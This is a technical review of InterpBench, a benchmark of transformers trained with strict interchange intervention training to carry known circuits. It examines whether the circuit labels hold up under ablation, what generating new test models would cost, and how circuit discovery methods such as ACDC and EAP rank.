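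The first 16 models trained on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task, with the Tracr model supplying the answers. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. Training for the later models could stop at 99.9% instead of 100%. All but one of them finished at or above 99.9% for ordinary accuracy, IIA and SIIA. The exception, which counts how often each token occurs, reached an SIIA of 99.6%. When Tan and colleagues later tried SIIT on 30 more programs from TracrBench, 21 of the trained models failed a check of their behaviour.

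The high-level model doesn't have to come from Tracr. For the IOI model, Gupta and colleagues wrote it by hand, as a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. One part finds a repeated name, another passes it on, and a third raises the scores of all the other names. RASP cannot express that last step, so writing the model by hand avoids one of Tracr's limits. The labels are coarser, though, because each part is aligned with a whole layer of the new six-layer model instead of a single head. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues (2025) trained a similar IOI model with SIIT.

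Published counts of the models in InterpBench differ slightly. Gupta and colleagues count 85 models based on Tracr circuits and one for IOI. Their two task lists have 85 rows in total, but both include the task of removing consecutive duplicates, under the same case number, so there are 84 different tasks. The repository has two IOI models, one of them trained to predict the next token throughout the text. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 models based on RASP programs and left out "the two IOI tasks". Both counts total 86, but 84 plus two fits the repository better. The contents of InterpBench have also changed over time. Gupta and colleagues' listing from before the expansion has no folder for one of the 16 evaluated tasks, so anyone who reports a score on InterpBench should say which models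 it covers.

The circuits are less varied than one would expect from the number of models. Khan and colleagues labelled every component in the 84 circuits and counted 163, an average of 1.94 per circuit, with a range of one to ten. Only 43 of the 163 are attention heads, so at least 41 of the circuits contain no heads. Many of the TracrBench tasks just apply a function, such as a square root or a sine, to each number separately, and one MLP layer can do that with a lookup table.

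Seven of the ten models in the batch that Arcuschin uploaded have identical ground-truth files of circuit edges. A discovery method should therefore return the same circuit for all seven, even though their tasks differ (one rounds numbers, another computes Fibonacci numbers).

Anders and Garriga-Alonso found that some of the early tasks did not work as intended and others were pure memorisation. They considered five the most robust: the fraction of x, the difference between bracket fractions, classifying tokens by frequency, removing consecutive duplicates, and extracting unique tokens. A high IIA does not rule out these problems, because a model can follow a badly written program perfectly.

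### Do the spare components stay out?

To find out whether the strictness loss was necessary, Gupta and colleagues trained a second version of the 16 models with that loss's weight set to zero, which is plain IIT. They swapped each component on a set of test inputs and measured its node effect, the share of input pairs for which the swap made the output wrong for the base input. For tasks with numerical outputs, they counted an output as wrong if its error was 0.05 or more.

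Under plain IIT, many spare components had a high node effect. The problem in the 3x + 2 example is therefore not just a theoretical possibility, because ordinary training produces it. Under SIIT, the same components had almost none:

| Task (SIIT models) | Node effect in the circuit | Highest node effect outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x so far | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Extract unique tokens | 0.13 to 1.00 | 0.04 |
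| Classify tokens by frequency | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Identity (output equals input) | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.01 |
| The other 12 tasks | 0.23 to 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the IOI model, parts of the circuit had effects between 0.48 and 1.00, and nothing outside it had an effect above 0.001. This gap is much wider than the one for the IOI circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small.

A component in the circuit can have a low effect without being faulty. Some components matter only for certain inputs, and swapping them often leaves the right answer unchanged even in the Tracr model. The identity task is harder to defend as a test case because at least one component in its circuit has no measurable effect. A method that selects components by their effect would omit it and score lower. In the other 15 models, every component in the circuit had a larger effect than every component outside it.

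A swap can make a model less confident without changing its answer, so counting wrong answers can miss the swap's effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured how much each swap changed the output probabilities in five tasks with categorical outputs. They scaled the result so that 0 means no change and 1 means as large a change as replacing the whole input. Most of the IIT models again had spare components with large effects, while the SIIT models had a clear gap between the effects of components inside and outside the circuit.

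By one rough measure, the strictness loss made the weights look only slightly less natural. On the fraction-of-x task, the divergence between the model's weight distribution and that of a normally trained model was 0.12 for IIT and 0.16 for SIIT, compared with 6.87 for Tracr.

This comparison is strong evidence against using plain IIT to make an answer key. It is weaker evidence that the SIIT labels are right, because measuring node effect uses the same kind of swap that the strictness loss trains the model to withstand. The result holds on held-out test inputs, but spare components may not stay irrelevant under another kind of ablation. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with zeros, some spare components had large effects.

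## Is the specified circuit the one the model really uses?

The effects that Gupta and colleagues found under zero ablation could mean that the specified circuit leaves out parts of the model's real circuit. SIIT does not rule this out, because it does not constrain constant contributions, inputs from outside the task, or the inner workings of heads.

### Ablating one component at a time

SIIT trains models to withstand resample ablation, so passing that test afterwards is weak evidence that a model uses the specified circuit. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the first 16 models with mean ablation, which training never uses. The results mostly agreed with the circuit labels. In 12 models, no component outside the circuit had a measurable effect, and in the other four, the largest effect of any such component was 0.09. Components in the circuit had effects of 0.11 to 0.80,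 except for one in the identity task that had no effect.

However, mean ablation leaves a constant output unchanged, just as resample ablation does, because a constant equals its own average. Only zero ablation removes it, and under zero ablation spare components had effects in eight of the 16 models. The effects were largest in the model that subtracts one bracket fraction from another (case 4 in InterpBench), where ablating the median spare component made 75% of answers wrong and ablating at least one made all of them wrong. None of these components had a measurable effect under the other two ablations, so constants are the likely explanation. Gupta and colleagues also found that most spare components with large effects under zero ablation have small outputs that vary little. Exceptions include an MLP layer in a model that counts words by length, and the researchers do not yet understand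 what that layer does.

Whether a constant belongs in the circuit depends on the purpose. Discovery methods usually look for components that carry information about the input, and a constant carries none. But running the circuit on its own requires the constants too. InterpBench's labels mostly cover only components that carry information about the input. The identity task is an exception, because one of its labelled components seems to contribute only a constant. Resample and mean ablation of that component have no effect, while zero ablation makes 35% of answers wrong.

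Zero ablation can also miss components that matter. In the spam-detection model (case 20), resampling the circuit's part of the network made every tested answer wrong, while zeroing it changed none. A method that relies on zero ablation could therefore score badly on InterpBench even if the labels are right.

### Ablating everything outside the circuit

If the circuit does all the work, the model should still answer correctly when all the spare components are ablated together. Gupta and colleagues tried this on the same 16 models. Seven of them are shown below:

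| Task (case) | Highest effect of one spare component, mean ablation | Highest effect of one spare component, zero ablation | Accuracy, all spare components mean-ablated | Accuracy, all spare components zero-ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify tokens by emoji (36) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Detect spam (20) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
| Count words by length (11) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 96.7% | 88.7% |
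| Reverse each word (37) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.7% | 54.8% |
| Repeat tokens in a cascade (26) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Difference of bracket fractions (4) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Fraction of x (3) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |

The median accuracy across all 16 models under joint mean ablation was about 86%, and only seven models reached 90%. The two lowest scores came from the two tasks with numerical outputs. Small errors count in these tasks, whereas a classification stays correct as long as the right class keeps the highest score. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had placed both numerical tasks among the five most robust, so a well-designed task does not guarantee a clean circuit.

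The fraction-of-x model got nothing right, although its strictness loss had the highest weight of the 16. This result depends partly on the tolerance, since an answer counts as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. Accuracy was 28.9% with a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% with 0.25 and 98.9% with 0.5. But the higher accuracies at looser tolerances mean little, because the right answers lie between 0 and 1. A model that always output 0.5 would be within 0.5 of every right answer, and an error of 0.25 turns 1/2 into 1/4 or 3/4.

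The circuit may still be computing the fraction if the ablation moved every answer by the same amount. Almost no answers were within 0.05 of the original, which suggests that they moved in one direction instead of scattering around the right values. The correlation between the original and ablated answers would settle this.

Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many components at once can push activations off-distribution, meaning that later layers receive combinations of values they never met in training. They expect realistic models to have the same problem. This is a good reply for zero ablation but a weaker one for mean ablation. If a spare component gave the same output on every input, its average would equal its usual output, and mean-ablating any number of such components would change nothing. The lost accuracy therefore suggests that some spare components still vary and that later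 layers respond when several change together. (If the averages mix different positions, a component that varies only with position could also cause a loss.)

The cascade task shows how large this joint effect can be. No spare component had a measurable effect on its own under mean ablation, but ablating them together lowered performance by 36 percentage points. Even ten components with effects just too small to register (0.005 each) would lower it by only about five points if those effects added up. One possible explanation is the backup behaviour that Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried about in the original training loop. Another is that an MLP layer produces nonsense when it receives an unfamiliar combination of inputs, as Gupta and colleagues suggest.

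A joint resample ablation would help tell these explanations apart. It would give all the spare components their outputs from a single other input, so their values would at least be consistent with each other. If accuracy recovered, the off-distribution explanation would look right; otherwise, the spare components would be doing part of the task. The published joint tests use only mean and zero ablation and cover only the first 16 models. The 69 later models may do better because their training swapped random sets of spare components at the same time.

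These failures matter for scoring because many discovery methods search for a subgraph that preserves the model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. On some InterpBench models, the specified circuit would fail that test, so a method could improve its behaviour score by adding components that are marked as mistakes. Tan and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared a graph network trained on circuit labels with subnetwork probing, which learns a mask that preserves behaviour. The graph network matched the labels better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks whole components (average precision 0.489 against 0.352), but its circuits preserved behaviour slightly less well (0.820 against 0.861, where higher is better).

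### Labels for heads and edges

An attention head has three inputs from the residual stream. Its query and key inputs determine where it attends, and its value input determines what it copies. The discovery methods that Gupta and colleagues evaluated treat these inputs as separate parts of the model, while SIIT constrains only the head's output. For example, in the Tracr program for the fraction-of-x model, `is_x` reaches the head through its value input. In the trained model, `is_x` could also reach the head partly through its key input, by making the head attend more to x. Labels copied from the program would then be wrong for the trained head.

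This is why Gupta and colleagues count a whole head as part of a circuit if any of its three inputs is, both in the answer key and in the method's answer. A method therefore gets full credit for picking the wrong input of the right head, so the benchmark can't measure how well methods explain attention.

Tan and colleagues had to choose between these levels when they trained their graph networks. They tried copying each head's label to all three inputs, and they tried combining the three predictions into one before comparing it with the label. Combining gave a higher cross-validation score in 18 of 23 comparisons and a lower score in three. We would expect this result if many of the copied labels are wrong, but combining also matches how they scored the networks, and that alone may explain the advantage.

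Edges have a similar problem. SIIT swaps whole components, never single edges, even though edge AUROC is computed over single edges. In a simple chain, the swaps rule out most wrong edges. But information that is the same in every input can take any route. A head might read its position directly from the input, as the key specifies, or from an MLP layer that passes it on. The third token is always in third place, so no swap would reveal which route the head uses.

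*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to check whether the models use their specified circuits. When three discovery methods were run on the 16 models, between 72% and 81% of their errors were missed edges from the specified circuits, and the rest were edges they wrongly added. The methods could be missing edges because they are weak, and two of the three rely on gradients, which are very small in these models. But they would also miss edges if the specified circuits contained some that the trained models do not use.

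### Is there only one right circuit?

Even if a model follows the specified circuit exactly, a different circuit might describe it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subgraph with the rest of the network removed, and 85 got every answer right.

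They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two ways of building XOR out of simpler logic gates, and judged the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the measure that SIIT trains to 100%. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to place them in the network. Across many such networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid placement. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the chosen algorithm is the only one that fits.

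The numbers would probably be lower for SIIT models. Méloux and colleagues' definition of a circuit does not require it to be minimal, so a working subgraph and a larger one that contains it count as two circuits. They also used ordinary training, which does nothing to discourage alternative circuits. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. The strictness loss goes some way toward meeting these criteria.

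For whole components, the key would be nearly unique if swapping any labelled component changed some answers and swapping any set of spare components changed none. A circuit that left out a labelled component would then make mistakes (unless several errors happened to cancel), and a circuit that included a spare one would be larger than necessary. The single-component results support the first condition for 15 of the first 16 models, but the joint mean ablations cast doubt on the second for many of them.

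Edges leave more room for alternative circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC three times on each of several versions of a copying task, using fresh data each time. In the largest language model tested, which had 1.4 billion parameters, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same version. Yet circuits from one run did about as well on another run's data as on their own. SIIT discourages the redundancy that probably makes this possible, so models trained with it may have fewer alternative circuits. But if some remain, a benchmark that accepts only one set of edges will mark correct answers as wrong.

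The same study shows why tests of whole components can't validate edge labels. The researchers kept only the edges that ACDC had selected in every version of the task. When they instead kept all the outgoing edges of the same components, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. An incomplete set of edges can therefore look adequate if the test leaves the missing edges in place.

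Preserving behaviour would not prove that a key is right, either. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared several methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Two scored almost the same (0.70 and 0.71) when everything outside their circuits was zeroed, but one found nine of the 15 reference heads and the other only five. The reference circuit is uncertain because people worked it out by hand, but the two circuits can't both be close to it.

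An answer key that also includes what each component computes needs further evidence. Khan and colleagues gave each of 163 InterpBench components one of five roles, such as averaging over positions, by tracing it back to a variable in the RASP program. These labels come from the specification, so they are right only if the trained model reproduces it. They then had language model agents run experiments on the components, and the agents chose the labelled role 67–79% of the time. Always choosing the most common role would have matched 44% of the labels, so the labels have some independent support. The disagreements are hard to interpret because the agents often made experimental mistakes.

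### Checks for a new model

The researchers behind *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checked their own test models before using them. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and used direct ablations to confirm that the rules relied on different components. Only then did they run circuit discovery on the six models that had passed. A generator of new test models could do the same, with these checks:

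1. **Behaviour.** Reload the saved weights and compare the model's answers with the program's on new inputs. Tan and colleagues had to exclude one released InterpBench model because it was defective, so success during training is not enough.
2. **Labelled components.** Measure interchange intervention accuracy for each component separately, on pairs of inputs where the swap should change the answer. On other pairs, a component that does nothing would pass. Reject the model if a labelled component has no effect.
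3. **Spare components.** Swap random sets of them, and then all of them together, and require the answers to stay the same.
4. **Circuit alone.** Mean-ablate everything outside the circuit, and then do the reverse.
5. **Edges.** Ablate every edge separately. The models that Tan and colleagues used have between 110 and 1,520 edges, few enough to test them all. If an edge's effect contradicts its label, reject the model instead of changing the label. ACDC also ablates edges, so a key rewritten to fit this test would favour it.

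The fourth check needs a baseline, because a model may get many answers right by guessing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two measures that include one. If m is the model's score on the task:

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))
completeness = (m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))
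```

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing because lower is better. Suppose a model scores 100% normally and 50% with everything ablated. If the circuit alone scores 64%, its faithfulness is only (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.28.

Zero ablation should not decide whether a model passes, because SIIT allows components outside the circuit to output constants that the rest of the model relies on. But the benchmark's maintainers should publish the zero-ablation results, so that developers whose methods use zero ablation know which models are fair tests of their methods. The maintainers should also supply corrupted inputs from the task's own distribution, since SIIT provides no guarantees for other inputs.

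These checks would reject many models. Requiring a faithfulness of 0.9 in the fourth check would have excluded at least nine of the first 16.

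## How many different new models can be made, and at what cost?

To make a new test model, somebody writes a program, Tracr compiles it into a circuit, and SIIT trains a transformer to follow that circuit. Suppose the task is to add each number in a list to the number before it, so that 3, 5, 4, 2 becomes 3, 8, 9, 6. (The first number has nothing before it and stays as it is.) In RASP, the program takes three lines:

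```
before = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
previous = aggregate(before, tokens)
pair_sum = previous + tokens
```

For each position, the first line selects the position before it, the second fetches the number there, and the third adds the two numbers. The circuit has three components: an MLP layer that computes `indices - 1`, an attention head in the next layer that fetches the previous number, and an MLP layer that adds.

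Compiling is fast, so nearly all the time goes into writing programs and training models, including models that fail their checks and are thrown away. A finished model may also have the same circuit as an existing one, and then it adds little to the benchmark.

### Writing the programs

Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, measured how well language models could write RASP. They collected 121 tasks, mostly by asking language models for ideas and picking the suitable ones. Their prompt explained RASP, included parts of Tracr's source code and up to 20 example programs, and then set a task with a sample input and output. A program counted as correct only if it passed five checks:

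1. It runs without errors.
2. It gives the right answers on 1,000 random lists of up to ten items. The right answers come from an ordinary Python function that a person wrote for the same task.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator, which filters out some programs that would not convert into equivalent weights.
4. It compiles without errors such as division by zero.
5. The compiled transformer gives the right answers on the same 1,000 lists.

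GPT-4-turbo had the highest pass rate. Given 20 examples and five tries at each task, it wrote correct programs for 57 of 101 tasks. The same model wrote correct Python for 96% of the tasks, so the difficulty was RASP rather than the tasks. RASP has no loops over the input, so a programmer has to express everything as operations on all positions at once. Most of the programs GPT-4-turbo got right were short. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each program by its number of RASP operations, the score fell to 0.29 out of 1.

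An earlier version of GPT-4 wrote 49 correct programs for the published collection, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 by hand. So in 2024, people still had to write more than half of the programs, including most of the hard ones.

The five checks can miss a mistake in a program if the Python function they rely on makes the same mistake. One of Thurnherr and Scheurer's example programs identifies prime numbers by trying every divisor from 2 up to, but not including, half the number. For 4, there are no divisors to try, so the program calls it prime. If the reference function did the same, the checks would not catch the error. The circuit label would still be correct, because a model trained on the program would make the same mistake in the same component. But a test of what that component computes would be scored against slightly wrong answers.

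The prompt also narrowed the range of programs with an instruction to avoid using `aggregate` to average over several positions, as the `frac_prevs` program does. Heads in the resulting circuits will therefore tend to copy from one position or count positions, and seldom average.

### What newer language models can write

Thurnherr and Scheurer expected language models to get better at this, and the figure of 57 out of 101 is now old. By late 2026, language models could skip the program and write a transformer's weights directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a file that defined a small transformer and asked it to fill in a function that sets every weight. Claude was not allowed to use any kind of training, and a separate audit checked for violations. The 13 algorithmic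 tasks included multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude had 30 to 50 attempts per run and saw its accuracy on 200 examples after each one.

All 26 runs, two for each task, produced a transformer that got all 2,000 hidden examples right. On average, the runs reached 99% accuracy on the visible examples within the first tenth of their attempts, and Claude spent the rest making the transformers smaller. Two cheaper models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also reached about 100%, but their transformers were hundreds of times larger.

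The whole study cost about $17,500, including long searches for models of brain activity, so the 102 transformer runs cost at most about $170 each on average. Runs for a benchmark would cost less, since there would be no need to try to shrink the models.

This experiment did not use RASP. But a language model that can set a transformer's weights so that it does multiplication can very probably write RASP programs too, since a compiler sets the weights for those. Writing programs is therefore unlikely to still be the main cost.

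Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, describes a similar result by Takehi and colleagues with GPT-6 Astra. According to Ahmed, GPT-6 Astra wrote small game-playing networks that beat trained ones, and it also wrote a Go-playing network with about 1.5 million parameters.

Circuit labels are less certain for weights written this way than for compiled ones. Tracr records which component holds each operation, but the closest thing to a record for these weights is the language model's code and its explanation of that code. Mehta and colleagues tested the explanations by having Claude describe each transformer in at most 200 words and asking a fresh session to rebuild it from the description alone. The rebuilt transformers for the algorithmic tasks were all fully accurate. On average, they had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared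 with 2,043 times for transformers that Claude built without a description. The descriptions clearly capture much of the design. But a rebuilt transformer can behave like the original without using the same heads for the same jobs, so confirming a circuit label would still require ablations.

Labels should come from the specification and be checked by ablation, because a language model that reads the finished weights can get them wrong. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools, and asked what the networks had learned. Claude correctly noticed that the outputs of one network fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order of a famous dataset. After Ahmed scrambled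 the weights so that the network no longer worked, Claude still guessed the same dataset, though with less confidence. These were mostly single runs on image classifiers, and Claude might do better on transformers or with tools.

A transformer written by a language model could also serve as the specification for SIIT, just as Gupta and colleagues used a hand-written model for the IOI task. This would allow circuits that RASP cannot express. But a language model that writes hundreds of circuits may keep reusing the same textbook designs. Mehta and colleagues found that Claude mostly translated known algorithms into weights, such as Euclid's method of repeated subtraction for the greatest common divisor.

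### Training time and yield

Training an InterpBench model usually took one to eight hours on an RTX A6000 graphics card. The result depends partly on the random starting point. Gupta and colleagues trained models for seven tasks, using ten random starting points per task, and measured them after 20 epochs. The standard deviation averaged about nine percentage points for interchange intervention accuracy and about eight for strict interchange intervention accuracy.

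Setting the strictness weight too low can also reduce these accuracies by as much as 20%. For the later models, Gupta and colleagues tried other combinations of loss weights and trained for up to 3,000 epochs. The figure of one to eight hours probably describes one successful run, so searching for good settings would take additional time.

Many runs fail altogether. Of the 30 TracrBench programs that Tan and colleagues tried, 21 produced models that failed the behaviour check and one did not compile within the time limit, which left eight usable models. With the training times from InterpBench, this gives a rough cost:

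```
GPU-hours per usable model = programs tried × hours per run ÷ models kept

low estimate:    30 × 1 ÷ 8 = 3.75
high estimate:   30 × 8 ÷ 8 = 30
```

The range of 3.75 to 30 GPU-hours is only illustrative, because it combines the hours from Gupta and colleagues with the yield from Tan and colleagues. The two groups may have used different hardware and model sizes. A failed run may also stop early or use its whole training budget.

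The yield may be unusually low. InterpBench had already used 59 of TracrBench's 121 programs, so the 30 candidates probably came from the remaining ones, which may be harder to train. Some failed runs might succeed if repeated with a new starting point or a different strictness weight, but not if the chosen architecture can't learn the program.

However, Tan and colleagues checked only the models' behaviour. Also requiring a faithfulness of 0.9 would leave at most seven of the first 16 InterpBench models. If new models did no better, getting one that passed would take roughly 9 to 69 GPU-hours. Even 69 hours is less than three days on one graphics card, and a benchmark's makers can train many models at once on separate cards.

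### Different tasks with the same circuit

A usable model is not necessarily a different one. InterpBench has separate models for squaring each number in a list (case 85), cubing it (case 64) and taking its cosine (case 70). Each of these programs is a single elementwise operation, which Tracr compiles into a lookup table in one MLP layer:

| Input | Square | Cube | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
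| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | −0.99 |

In all three cases, the circuit has the same component, the MLP layer, and the same two edges, from the input to the MLP layer and from the MLP layer to the output. Only the stored answers differ. Cosine is harder to compute by hand, but that doesn't change the circuit because the model just looks up the answer. Judging by their descriptions, nearly 40 of the 59 tasks that InterpBench took from TracrBench apply a function to each number separately in this way.

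Whether a model counts as new depends on which kind of method the benchmark is for. These three models are nearly the same test for a circuit discovery method, which could ignore the model, always answer "input, first MLP layer, output", and get a perfect score on all three. But they are three different tests for a method that explains what a component computes, because the explanation "squares the number" is wrong for two of them.

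Tan and colleagues needed a definition of related models, because they were training a predictor on some circuits and testing it on others. They treated two models as related if at least one of five tests found a match. The program for adding neighbouring numbers shows how most of them work:

1. **Same template.** The programs are identical after standardising names and replacing constants with placeholders. Changing `indices - 1` to `indices - 2` gives a match.
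2. **Same structure.** The programs have the same arrangement of steps and expressions once task-specific details are gone.
3. **Same behaviour.** An analysis of the programs certifies that they always give the same answers, as with `previous + tokens` and `tokens + previous`.
4. **Same circuit.** The circuits have the same components and edges when each attention head counts as one unit. Replacing the plus sign with a multiplication sign should give a match here, since the same MLP layer would do the multiplying.
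5. **Same shape.** One circuit turns into the other if we rename its components, as long as each one keeps its role. Using head 3 instead of head 1 in the same layer gives a match.

They also chained the matches together. If model A matches B on one test and B matches C on another, all three go into one group, even when A and C have little in common.

Applying these rules shrank the collection a great deal:

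| Step | Change | Models left |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench models based on RASP programs | | 84 |
| Remove a defective model | −1 | 83 |
| Remove models with the same circuit as a kept one | −48 | 35 |
| Remove relatives of models in the test set | −2 | 33 |
| Add the new models from TracrBench | +8 | 41 |

The 48 duplicates had the same circuits as eight of the remaining models, so these 56 models had at most eight circuits between them. The 41 remaining models formed 23 unrelated groups. Sixteen of these groups had one model each in the test set, and the other seven had 25 between them.

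The eight new models added little variety. Five were in a single group with three InterpBench models, and no circuit in that group had more than three edges. A sixth was in another group with InterpBench models. The 30 candidate programs therefore produced at most two new kinds of circuit. At one to eight hours per run, each new kind took at least 15 to 120 GPU-hours.

Much of this expense is avoidable, because all five tests compare programs or specified circuits, and both exist before training starts. A benchmark's makers can generate many programs, compile them, discard those related to earlier ones, and train only the rest. The cost per new kind of circuit would then be close to the cost per usable model, unless larger circuits fail more often in training. They may well do so, since most of the eight surviving models have tiny circuits.

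The number of groups is only a rough measure of variety. Chaining can put quite different circuits in the same group, which makes the count too low. The tests can also miss similarities. For example, two circuits with different shapes might both begin with the same sorting routine. Tan and colleagues say the tests don't fully capture when two models are related.

### The same task with different mechanisms

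A new task can have an old circuit, and an old task can also have a new one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs for one task, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and then check the result in different ways. One of these checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, for instance. The other two don't sort, and instead look for repeated numbers. (With ten places and ten possible numbers, a list without repeats must contain all of them.)

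Six programs were assembled from routines already in InterpBench, so the new circuits required little new code. Training with SIIT then produced 100 models for each program, with two to six layers, two to eight heads and residual streams 32 to 2,048 dimensions wide. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, which is a looser standard than InterpBench's, but the results show that one program can supply many models.

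Sun and Toneva wanted to tell whether two models use the same mechanism without first identifying the mechanism. Their measure, called congruity, compares the models' internal activations. The distance between two models is small if a linear transformation can turn either model's activations into the other's.

To compare models A and B, the procedure takes another model, A*, that is known to work in the same way as A. If A is at least as close to A* as it is to B, the procedure scores a point. It does the same for B with a relative of its own, B*, and repeats both comparisons n times with fresh relatives. With s for the total number of points:

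```
congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |
```

If A and B share a mechanism, A* is no closer to A than B is, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way. Over 100 repetitions, A might score 52 points and B 50, which makes s/n 1.02 and the congruity 0.98. If the mechanisms differ, each model is nearly always closer to its own counterpart (A* for A) than to the other model. With 100 points for A and 99 for B, s/n is 1.99 and the congruity is 0.01.

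Models that followed the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure separated the two approaches almost completely. The average among the four sorting programs was 0.43, which is reasonable because they share their first half. A benchmark's makers would still have to decide whether a model that is 43% congruent with an old one counts as new.

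The measure also gave plausible results on language models. Earlier researchers had found that the Pythia models use a different circuit from GPT-2 for the IOI task. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other.

Congruity could detect a similarity that the five tests miss, such as the shared sorting routine. But it needs trained models, so it can only reject a duplicate after the duplicate has been trained. It therefore makes sense to run the tests on programs and circuits first, and to measure congruity only for the models that pass.

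Writing several algorithms for one task also helps expose a method that merely recognises the task from the model's answers and returns the circuit it has seen for that task before. Such a method would be right on every new sorting model with the same layout, but wrong on the first model that does the same task by counting.

### Which methods each kind of new model can expose

New models can differ from old ones in five main ways, listed here from the weakest kind of novelty to the strongest:

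| What is new | Main cost | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A training run | A threshold that happened to suit the old weights |
| Positions of the circuit's heads | Almost nothing | A stored list of head numbers for each task |
| Program, with an old circuit | A short program and a training run | Settings tuned to the old tasks, or stored descriptions of components |
| Circuit | A longer program, tests for relatedness and a training run | A habit of returning the most common circuits |
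| Generator | Building and checking a new process | A rule that fits every circuit from the old generator |

Retraining a model from new starting weights changes its details but not its known circuit. This can reveal that a method's threshold was tuned to weak edges in the old models, but not that the method has memorized the circuit.

Reordering the heads within a layer requires no training. Their order does not affect what the layer computes, because their outputs are added together. A benchmark's makers can swap the weights of heads 1 and 3, update the answer key, and get a model that gives exactly the same outputs. In a model with four heads per layer, the circuit for adding neighbouring numbers has four possible arrangements, and a circuit with one head in each of three layers has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Reordering the heads catches a method that has memorised "layer 2, head 3", but a method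 that ignores head numbers will get the same score as before.

At least 41 InterpBench circuits have no attention heads to move. Their MLP operations can't be moved either, because the alignment keeps each one in its original layer, and each layer has only one MLP. A new model trained to square numbers, for example, will therefore always have the same answer key as the old one. To change the key, the makers would need to use a deeper model and allow the operation to go in any of its MLP layers.

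Replacing squaring with cubing changes how much each ablation affects the output, so it can expose method settings that suited the old task. It can also expose an explanation method that has learned to output "squares the number" for any model with this circuit. But a discovery method that always returns the first MLP layer will still be right, because the circuit is still in that layer.

Such a method fails on a new circuit. For example, if the task is to add neighbouring numbers, it misses both the attention head and the second MLP layer. A new circuit also comes with a new program and new weights, so it tests for most of the weaker kinds of overfitting too. Ten models with unrelated circuits are therefore more useful in a benchmark than 50 that each look up a different function.

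Even a new circuit may share a pattern with all the old ones, such as having exactly one circuit head in every layer. Avoiding such a pattern can require a different compiler, training recipe or source of programs. Somebody then has to confirm that the new process produces correct labels. Changing only part of the process may not be enough. For example, if Claude wrote the specifications directly, neither RASP nor Tracr would shape the circuits, but a model trained on those specifications with SIIT might still have the very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues found in their models.

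## Do results hold on other generated models and on ordinary language models?

A ranking of interpretability methods on generated models is useful only if it also holds on other generated models and on the language models that researchers want to understand. Since InterpBench's original ranking in 2024, one group has rerun the same methods on a different selection of models, and another has compared related methods on generated and pretrained models.

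### The 2024 ranking

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit discovery methods on their first 16 models:

- ACDC works back from the output and deletes every edge whose replacement barely changes the answer.
- Node subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over components, with a penalty for each component it keeps.
- Edge subnetwork probing learns the same kind of mask over edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once from the gradient of the loss.
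- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages that gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input.

EAP scores an edge by multiplying the change in its value by the slope of the loss at the clean value. Suppose corrupting the input moves an edge's value from 0 to 1, and the loss stays at 0 until the value passes 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The slope at the start is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0 even though replacing it raises the loss by 1. EAP-IG averages the slope at points between the clean and corrupted values. The slope is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so the average is 1, which matches the true effect.

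ACDC came out ahead of three of the other four methods on edge AUROC:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Node probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
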